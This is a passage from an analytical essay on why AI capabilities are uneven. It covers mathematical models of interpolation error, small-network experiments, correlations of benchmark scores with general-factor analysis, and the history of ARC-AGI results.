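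The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the network was never told the goal and had to infer it from examples that never started near it. A person who has heard the rules knows that a solved board needs no moves. Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably have fixed the problem. A large language model can read the rules, and it has trained on a huge number of other tasks that might teach it to check whether a job is already done.

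### Gans's model of uneven knowledge

Bhatia's network was reliable where its training examples were dense and unreliable where it had none. The economist Gans had formalized a similar idea in January, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Gans wanted to explain why people find it so hard to tell when they can rely on an AI system.

In the model, every question is a point on a line, with similar questions close together, and its correct answer is a number. The correct answer drifts up and down at random along the line, following Brownian motion. The expected squared difference between the answers to two questions is v times the distance between the questions, where v is the variance per unit of length (Gans sets it to 1). The AI system has the correct answers at points scattered at random along the line. For any question in between, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight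 line between the nearest known answers on either side. Under these assumptions, no other method has a smaller expected squared error.

Take a gap of length L and a question at distance d from its left end. With only the left-hand answer to go on, the expected squared error would be v × d. The right-hand answer reduces this by v × d²/L, which leaves:

error at d = v × d − v × d²/L = v × d × (L − d) / L

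The error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is vL/4. If the question is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, the average of d is L/2 and the average of d² is L²/3. Therefore:

average error = v × (L/2) − v × (L²/3)/L = vL/2 − vL/3 = vL/6

So a gap twice as long has twice the average error. Most questions also fall in long gaps. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but a person at a random place on the bridge is on the long span 80% of the time, so the span they are on has an average length of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

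The effect is larger for points scattered at random. With an average of λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. The chance that a question falls in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap around a question is the average of L² divided by the average of L. For randomly scattered points the average of L² is 2/λ², and:

average gap around a question = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

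The gap that contains a user's question has an expected length of 2/λ, twice the average. The expected error is therefore (v/6) × (2/λ) = v/(3λ), double the v/(6λ) for a gap of average length. A benchmark with one question from each gap would measure only half the error that users experience.

Doubling the density of known points halves the expected error, from v/(3λ) to v/(6λ). But the gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average length, because the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their average at any density. In the bridge example, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of their time on the long one.

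Gans uses this result to explain why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve. The result is less useful for judging whether a system is good enough, which depends on the absolute size of the errors. In the next table, v is 1 and the largest acceptable error is one third, the expected error at the starting density. The table shows the share of questions whose expected error exceeds that limit, calculated from Gans's equations.

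| Density of known points | Average gap | Average gap around a question | Expected error | Questions above the acceptable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 39% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 12% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1% |

The relative unevenness is the same in every row, but almost all of the unacceptable errors disappear after two doublings. If the acceptable level of error were the human level, the system would have gone from failing on more than a third of questions to failing on about one in a hundred. A system can therefore progress rapidly towards the human level while its relative unevenness stays constant.

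The profile can also become more even, depending on where the new points go. Gans proves that one extra point reduces the average error most if it splits the longest gap in half. A new support in the middle of the 8-metre span would cut the average span underfoot from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in the middle of the 2-metre span would cut it only to 6.6. A developer who keeps adding training data in areas that are already well covered would make the profile less even.

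Extra reasoning can also make a model's abilities more even. Gans treats it as a second, independent estimate of the answer, which the system combines with the first. If the second estimate has an error of 1, reasoning reduces an error of 9 to 0.9 but an error of 1 only to 0.5. Reasoning therefore helps most with the hardest questions and limits how bad an answer can be.

The model simplifies real systems by arranging all questions along one line, assuming that the known points are equally likely to fall anywhere, and giving the system the best possible way of filling the gaps. Gans says that the model uses Brownian motion to make the mathematics manageable, and that the world is not literally like this.

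The most important omission from Gans's model for the two readings is the learning of general rules, which Brownian motion makes impossible. Each stretch of the random walk is independent of the others, so the answers in one part of the line contain no pattern that would help in another. But much of what people know follows general rules. A child who has learned long multiplication can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, however far they are from the textbook examples. If the correct answers in Gans's model lay on a straight line, a system that discovered this could answer every question from two known points.

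Gans allows the density to stand for better internal representations as well as more data, because better representations effectively bring questions closer together. The model then includes some generalisation, but it can't distinguish a system that has memorised more from one that has understood more. Gans works out what follows if a system only fills in the gaps between known answers, but provides no evidence that language models do only that.

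### Tsiokos's experiment with two known layers

In Gans's model, errors come only from the distance to the nearest known points. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for other sources of error by training tiny networks on a game in which every intermediate step has a known correct value.

Each round of the game shows a board with four weights, each in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. Only the total in slot 1 affects what happens next. A total of 1 or less makes the board "low", a total of 2 or more makes it "high", and anything in between is neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. When it is on, those probabilities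 are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

The upper layer of the task is to predict the probabilities for the next board. To do this exactly, a network needs the category of the present board and the position of the switch, which depends on earlier boards. Tsiokos trained usually three networks for each condition, each with about 40,000 weights, on this prediction alone. To see what they had learned about the totals, he used probes, which are simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity.

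The networks learned the lower layer only where the upper one depended on it. A probe could read the total in slot 1 about a third of the time before training and 97% to 98% of the time afterwards. For the other four slots, which did not matter, the figure fell from around 30% to between 5% and 10%. In a version of the game where any of the five totals could matter, all five became readable. Vafa and colleagues got a similar result with Othello.

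The predictions were excellent on average. On specially constructed sequences, however, the worst errors were about 0.25, the whole difference between the two sets of probabilities. Errors would be about that large if the networks had the switch the wrong way round. In a later series of runs, Tsiokos checked which of the 24,435 possible boards each network treated as belonging to the wrong category. The three networks together made 473 such errors, and 433 of these involved totals at a boundary between categories, although fewer than 4% of boards have such totals.

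Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time while keeping the training data the same. The table gives the number of misread boards in each of three runs.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the network's own estimate of the totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Train on the exact probabilities instead of random outcomes | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Supply exact totals as separate on/off inputs instead of fractions | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

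The networks in the first row had also been trained to output the totals, and they got most of them right, but their predictions did not use that output until Tsiokos connected the two. Before then, despite the extra training, they misread more boards than networks trained on the prediction alone. Removing the randomness from the training targets almost eliminated the misreadings in two runs and made the third run worse.

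These results count against coverage as a complete explanation, because networks with the same training data failed to very different degrees. They fit the gaps reading fairly well, since several distinct faults contributed and some had their own remedies. The probe results fit the different-competence reading better, because the networks learned what the task demanded and little else. Tsiokos examined 42 failing sequences and could not explain 19 of them. Even with exact totals as separate inputs, only one of the three networks in the table's last row met all of his criteria.

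Tsiokos declares an interest in the outcome because he developed Six Birds Theory, a general account of how one level of description builds on another. The theory inspired both the layered game and the hypothesis that a network trained on the upper layer also learns the lower one. The experiments only partly supported that hypothesis, which makes it less likely that his interest shaped the result, and he registered the criteria for each of the six studies before running it. The small scale is a bigger concern. He studied one type of game with three runs per condition, on networks millions of times smaller than a leading language model, and he leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

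### How text and images are encoded

Giving each total its own input, instead of entering it as a fraction, removed nearly all of the misreadings in Tsiokos's last comparison, although the information was identical. Fractions may have caused misreadings because they give neighbouring totals similar values, though he did not test this explanation. For example, a total of 12 units enters the network as 0.333 and a total of 13 as 0.361, but the boundary between low and neutral lies between them.

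Language models have a related problem with spelling. They receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, and software replaces each token with its index in a table. A word such as "strawberry" may be split into two or three tokens, and their index numbers don't show which letters they contain. Models were notorious for miscounting the letters in that word, though Karpathy says developers have since patched this failure.

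Encoding made the question harder than it looks to a person, who can see the letters. But it can't be the full explanation, because the training text contains plenty of information about spelling, and models that miscounted the letters could usually spell the word out correctly when asked. They had learned the spelling but did not use it to count, much as Tsiokos's networks could output the totals without using that output in their predictions.

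The software usually cuts a picture into small squares and converts the colour values in each into a list of numbers. Text therefore reaches the network somewhat like Tsiokos's separate inputs, and images more like his fractions. The analogy is loose, but it fits with the large share of errors on Humanity's First Exam that were visual. The software can also lose fine details when it shrinks a picture.

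It is often hard to tell whether encoding causes a gap. August (2026) spent several hours that July testing leading models on jigsaw puzzles and found the models "shockingly bad", but did not know why. Jigsaws depend on the exact shape of edges, so a coarse encoding is a plausible cause. A lack of practice is just as plausible, because people rarely write down which piece goes where.

Failures caused by encoding support the gaps reading, because a sharper image or a different way of dividing text could remove a whole group of them without changing how well the model generalises, just as glasses help someone read without making them cleverer.

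### The lack of lasting learning

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Anything it learns during a conversation exists only in that conversation's text, and is lost unless other software saves the text and supplies it again. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the Hendrycks test. Fixed weights also limit how well models can do work that people learn on the job. Mollick's corrections improved Fable's website but did not change Fable, so another user could get the same joyless first attempt the next day.

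Developers could in principle keep training a model on what happens in use. One obstacle is that new training can damage old abilities. Tsiokos showed this by taking three networks that added up the totals perfectly and training them further on the prediction alone. After adjusting their weights just once, the networks got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right. With steps a tenth of the size, they still got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right.

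Two remedies worked. Blocking the new training from changing the part of the network that calculated the totals kept all 1,555 cases correct. Training on the totals and the prediction together left at most 16 of the 24,435 boards wrong. Both remedies are harder to apply to a language model. Developers seldom know which weights an ability depends on, and training on old and new material together would have to cover everything the model can already do. But a network with billions of weights may have much more room for new skills than one with 40,000.

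The lack of lasting learning looks like a separate cause, since it has its own mechanism and doesn't explain why a model miscounts mugs. Everything needed to count them is in one picture and one question, so even a perfect long-term memory would not help. But almost any skilled job depends on learning from experience, so this gap is difficult to reconcile with the claim that only a few specialised abilities are missing.

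### Separate causes or a common one

Karpathy's newer example of a baffling failure is a question from someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. In April 2026, leading models might still advise walking because it is so close. To answer correctly, a model has to combine two familiar facts in a slightly unusual question. The network receives the wording of the question intact, and the answer requires no memory of earlier conversations. The training data also contains the necessary knowledge, since it surely includes thousands of descriptions of people driving through car washes.

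In the essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala treats such failures as symptoms of a common cause. He collected simple tasks that early 2025 models failed, including a sliding puzzle and games of tic-tac-toe. He was certain that models could easily do any of these tasks after being trained on them, but he argues that they should not have needed that training. If everything else they had learned did not carry over to tasks this simple, he doubts that the same kind of system can deal with anything really new.

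Verifiable rewards and the mixture of data can both be part of this argument, even though they seem to give each subject's gap a separate cause. Having too few chess games in the data, or no reward for elegant code, leaves a gap only because training on other subjects does too little to fill it. Sutskever's remark about how poorly models generalise compared with people concerns the same weakness. Encoding and the lack of lasting learning don't depend on that weakness in this way, so they are better evidence for separate causes.

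Sotala also said that later models passing his tests would not change his mind, because laboratories might have trained them on those tasks. That is reasonable for any fixed list of questions, but it means that only new tasks can provide evidence against his view. Some already do, such as the unpublished physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved, which a system that could not generalise would not have managed. The common cause, if there is one, must therefore be a weakness that affects some tasks far more than others.

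Even if the gaps have a common cause, it might be fairly simple to fix. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that current training methods produce networks that rely on shallow solutions. Gwern proposes using networks with far more weights than the task needs, and training them with large adjustments and strong penalties against memorising. This is meant to trigger grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples switches, sometimes suddenly, to a rule that also works on new ones. Gwern calls the idea speculative. If it were right, the gaps would share a cause and today's models would lack something general, as the different-competence reading holds, but a single change in training might supply it.

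## Testing whether a model's abilities rise together

If language models have a general ability, a model that beats others at mathematics should usually beat them at programming, reading and most other tasks. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied psychologists' statistical methods to models' benchmark scores. Models' scores rise together even more closely than people's do, but this can happen for several reasons, only some of which involve a general ability.

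### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise together exactly along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly along a straight line as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites research that found an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of human tests.

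Spearman suggested that a single quantity, g, explained these correlations. Psychologists now call it the general factor, and it accounts for roughly 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

This statistical pattern does not establish that one underlying ability causes it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute calls the pattern "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g". Researchers have replicated the pattern in many human populations and several animal species, but they disagree about the cause because other mechanisms would produce the same correlations.

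Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small, independent processes, and that scores correlate because the tests happen to share some of them. Suppose the mind has 1,000 equally important processes and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will have a correlation of about 250/500, or 0.5. Psychologists find correlations of about that size in people, even though none of the processes in the example is general. According to a newer theory, mutualism, abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn history.

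### How principal component analysis extracts a general factor

Researchers can extract a general factor with principal component analysis. They first rescale the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the result. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and if all its weights are positive, researchers treat it as the general factor. Further components capture the remaining differences, and each is uncorrelated with the others.

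The simplest case has K tests, with the same positive correlation r between every pair. The best weights are then all equal to 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is the total of all the entries in the table of correlations, divided by K. That table contains K entries of 1, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and K(K − 1) entries of r:

variance of the first component = [K + K(K − 1) × r] / K = 1 + (K − 1) × r

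The K rescaled tests have a total variance of K, so:

share of the first component = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

For four tests, the share is (1 + 3r)/4. It is 25% if the tests are uncorrelated, so a share of 25% is no sign of a general factor. It rises to 62.5% if r is 0.5 and 100% if r is 1. The share also depends on the number of tests. A correlation of 0.5 gives 75% with two tests but only 54% with twelve, so it is risky to compare percentages from different studies.

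In practice the correlations are never all equal. If r is their average, equal weights still give the share in the formula, but other weights may give a larger one, so the formula gives the lowest possible share.

Many researchers use a related method, factor analysis, which is meant to explain only what the tests have in common. It usually gives somewhat lower percentages.

### How strongly models' scores correlate

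Ilić and Gignac treated language models as the test-takers. They took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The 12 tests covered mathematics, factual knowledge, reading and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. They used a form of factor analysis that allowed for a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In a principal component analysis of the same correlations, the first component would have accounted for at least 75%.

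Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Several of the models' tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck affected the scores less, which raises correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also narrower than a full set of human intelligence tests, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But narrowness probably isn't the whole explanation, because even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

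Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or "achievement", meaning accumulated knowledge and practised skill. Most of the models were also small, with a median of about 7 billion weights, so the result may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found a less unified structure across 29 models and 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. This suggests that improving one ability can damage another, although most users care only about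 following instructions, which is a different goal from predicting text.

The three factors are based on fairly little data. The statistical model fitted poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attribute to the small sample, though a second method produced similar factors. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Both scored above 3 on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, while no other model scored much above 1. The two account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. The factor may therefore mostly reflect something OpenAI did better than its competitors in 2022.

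In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, compared 17 newer benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method) using rank correlation, which considers only the order in which the models finish. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI takes these correlations as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities.

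The result is impressive, but the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and the first three are all well suited to verifiable rewards. The correlations are much weaker evidence about whether a model good at mathematics also has good taste or judgement.

### Krakauer's analysis of how the general factor has changed

The strength of the general factor may also change as developers adopt new methods. To study this, Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and nobody goes back to test old models on new ones. His comparison over time therefore uses only the 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

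He divided the models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis on each. The table's last column gives the share calculated from the average correlation r as (1 + 3r)/4.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component | Share from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92% |
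| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

The general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when laboratories mostly followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data. A model's position on one scale then predicted its scores on the four tests almost completely. The share fell to 64% in the last period, when OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 introduced long written reasoning before the answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was appearing, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts.

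The formula reproduces the first three shares but gives 57% for the last period, seven points below the actual share. One would expect this gap if the correlations had become very unequal, with some pairs of tests still closely related and others hardly at all. The first component in that period was 1.8 times as large as the second, so the second accounted for about 35% of the variance, up from about 6% in early 2024.

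However, the last period contains only four models. If scores are normally distributed and two tests are unrelated, a sample of four models will show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, half the time. An average of 0.43 is therefore very uncertain. Four models can also produce at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are noise.

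High scores could also have weakened the correlations. As Krakauer notes, a benchmark stops being informative when leading models approach full marks, because their scores no longer differ much. If four models score between 90% and 93% on a test, the differences may be mostly chance, and chance differences on one test don't correlate with those on another. So the fall to 64% could have come partly from tests becoming too easy rather than from a change in how the models' abilities were related.

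The evidence of a decline before the reasoning models arrived is somewhat better. Krakauer repeated the analysis with a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The first component's share fell from 92% in the period that ended in March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, though each period included only seven models, which is still a small sample. He attributes the fall to laboratories beginning to specialise, for example by training models specifically for code. The reasoning models can't explain it, because nearly all of them came later.

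Krakauer also tested whether components this large could arise by chance. He shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real relationship between the tests, and recalculated the components each time. The real first component was larger than at least 99% of the shuffled ones in all seven of his analyses, but the second never passed the 95% threshold. He could not run the test on the last period, which had only four models. The data therefore support a general factor in every period he could test, but only suggest a second dimension.

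When he instead pooled the models, adding them one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. The decline appears only when each period is analyzed separately, because in the pooled data the very large differences between old and new models obscure the smaller differences among recent ones.

### Apparent trade-offs between abilities

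Krakauer then removed the general factor from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with difficult science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), but the correlation between school mathematics and difficult science was −0.80. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as evidence that models gain on one ability at the expense of another.

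The negative average is mostly a result of the method. All five benchmarks had almost the same weight in the general factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. What is left must add up to about zero for every model, and if one remainder is positive, others have to be negative. With five remainders of equal variance that always add up to zero, the average correlation r between them follows from the variance of their sum:

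0 = 5 + 20 × r, so r = −1/4

The observed average of −0.24 is almost exactly this value, and would appear even if no ability ever came at the expense of another.

The benchmark grouping could still be real, but it was not very stable. With each period's general factor removed, the correlation between competition mathematics and difficult science dropped from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two periods with seven models each. The opposition between school mathematics and difficult science hardly changed. But it describes relative strengths, so a model that is unusually good at school mathematics for its overall level can still be better at science than most other models.

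### Why scores can rise together without a general ability

The simplest alternative explanation for the correlations is that later models are better at everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. One of its benchmarks, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released six years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, even if the tests require unrelated abilities.

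Krakauer estimated how much this matters by fitting a straight line to the scores on each of the five benchmarks over time. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance. He then analyzed only how far each model scored above or below the line for its date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71. Even school mathematics and difficult science correlated at 0.47. The passage of time therefore inflates the general factor but does not account for most of it.

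Model size could also explain why abilities rise together. In a sample of 4,395 models and 19 kinds of task, Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of weights in each model. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When Kearns included size in the analysis and transformed the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, that factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size.

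But his comparison doesn't isolate size. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same as before, so the transformation seems to have caused most of the split. Even if size explains much of the correlation, a larger network may have more general ability or just room for more separate skills.

Nearly all models also learn from overlapping collections of web text, and laboratories work towards the same well-known benchmarks. Suppose a company doubles its spending on data and hires separate teams to improve mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Its next model will improve in all three, and a factor analysis will show a strong general factor, even if each team's work improved only its own area.

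Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes this as the difference between a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation. In the deep case, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, abilities are independent, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. The deep explanation fits the gaps reading better, and the contingent one fits the different-competence reading. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, so we can't decide between the readings from the correlations alone.

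The evidence beyond the general factor slightly favours the contingent explanation. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding, a visual puzzle test and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark.

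Models from Anthropic's Claude family had the five highest scores on this component, and OpenAI models, including GPT-5, had the five lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This suggests that training on one kind of task does not improve all abilities equally. But the effect is small compared with the general factor, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, so it regards this as only a bit of evidence.

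A stronger test would use a benchmark unlike anything in the training data. If models' scores on it still followed the general factor, the contingent explanation would be harder to defend, because nobody would have worked on that ability. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### Weaknesses that all models share

None of these analyses can detect a weakness that every model has to the same degree. A correlation depends on how far each model's score is from the average, so subtracting the same number of points from every model's score on a test leaves it unchanged. The table below shows invented scores for four models on a written test and a picture test.

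| Test-taker | Written test | Picture test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |
| Model C | 80% | 40% |
| Model D | 90% | 50% |
| Average adult | 70% | 95% |

The models' scores on the two tests have a correlation of exactly 1, and the first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance. Yet the best model scores 45 points below the average adult on the picture-understanding test. If every model gained 45 points on that test, the best would match the average adult, but the correlation and the general factor would not change.

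The most extreme case is an ability that all the models lack completely. They would all score zero on a test of it, so the standard deviation would be zero too. Calculating a correlation requires dividing by the standard deviation, so the test's correlation with any other test would be undefined, and researchers would have to leave it out. Long-term memory storage could be an example, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for it on the Hendrycks test.

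The ADeLe Team, researchers who developed a different way of describing models' abilities, makes this argument against using factor analysis on AI systems. The argument applies equally to strengths that all models share. Psychologists can study the same factors for decades because human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but the population of language models changes every few months, and an ability can disappear from the analysis once every new model has it. The team blames changing populations and narrow sets of tests for the disagreement about whether models have one factor, two or three.

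Models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and also have jagged profiles, though the group considers these claims inconsistent too. The underlying factors describe how models differ from each other, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. Models can all have very similar profiles whose shape no person shares.

Including people among the test-takers would expose a gap that all the models share, and in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) a single scale could no longer rank both people and models. Another solution is to avoid comparing models with each other. The ADeLe Team defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a question demands, and then examines how often a model succeeds as the demands increase. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, the resulting profile depends only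 on that model's own answers, so a weakness remains visible even if every other model has it. But people choose the list of abilities, so a weakness in an ability that nobody thought to include will still go unnoticed.

Evidence points to a strong general factor in models' abilities, alongside a gap with people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They also gave ten models written and picture versions of three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental abilities.

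In one of these, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people, who had no record of their moves, averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the harder picture version. The models received a full record, but several scored near zero. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description. The description contained no new information, so GPT-5 could evidently solve the problem but had trouble using what was in the picture.

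People and models also did worse on different versions of a pattern-completion test. People averaged 81% on the picture version, according to earlier research, but only 43% to 44% on written versions. The models did better on the written versions than on the picture version. An analysis of models alone, using only written benchmarks, would miss this contrast however many models it covered.

The visual weakness varied by model, with scores on the picture versions of the token test ranging from 0 to 1 across the ten models. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score on the easier version and 0.79 on the harder one. Haznitrama and colleagues limited how much the models could reason on each turn, so some might have done better with a higher limit.

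The models' average score across all three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which suggests that general progress helps with these tasks too. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. The sample had at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher. If it is that low, a model's standing on the general factor is almost no help in predicting how well it will do on those picture puzzles.

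## Following how gaps close

The history of how developers have fixed particular failures provides another test of the two readings. If models generalise poorly, as the different-competence reading holds, fixing one failure should do little to fix others like it. To use a failure as evidence, one has to know when somebody identified it, when models overcame it, whether developers trained specifically for that task or their models had improved in general, and whether models got better at related tasks at the same time. The last of these is the hardest to find out and the most useful for choosing between the readings.

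### What the three versions of ARC-AGI test

ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of tests of how well a system copes with new tasks, has the longest dated record. Version 1, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Version 2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds over an average puzzle in version 1 and about 300 in version 2. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which maintains the tests and runs a yearly competition.

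Version 3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Without instructions, the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games and the rest of the set.

The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished it on their first attempt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

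That score also depends on how few actions the player uses. If h is the median number of actions among people who finished a level, and a model finishes it in a actions, then:

score for the level = (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people do gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the test stops any model that goes beyond that. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has one fifteenth of the weight and the last has a third. A model that finished only the first level of every game, with five times as many actions as people, would score about 0.3%. The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when version 3 appeared, so they had probably got little further than the opening levels, which the designers made easy on purpose.

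### How models solved versions 1 and 2

GPT-3 solved none of version 1 in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles in December 2024, at about $26 each. With 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%, at about $4,560 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

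General improvement and targeted training both contributed. Writing out long reasoning before answering is a general method that also made models much better at programming. Models that don't use it still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. But OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested the model without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had raised the score.

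The foundation later found a sign that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training of Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers that stand for colours. While solving one, Gemini correctly matched numbers to colours, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on very many puzzles of this kind. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning. After millions of these, any new puzzle will be close to one the model has practised, like a question in a short gap in Gans's model.

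Scores fell sharply on version 2. The two versions of GPT-5 that Fourati cites solved about 10% and 18% of it, and the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% with a small model trained on artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, and that four teams passed 85%.

Some of these systems depend heavily on their designers' choices. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard for version 2. Several copies of an open-weight language model write and test programs that might solve the puzzle, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices about design and training. By contrast, Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch,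 that scored 35.69%. GPT-3 was about 2,300 times larger. A network that small can't hold much knowledge about anything besides the puzzles, so a system can evidently solve a third of version 2 without being general in any ordinary sense.

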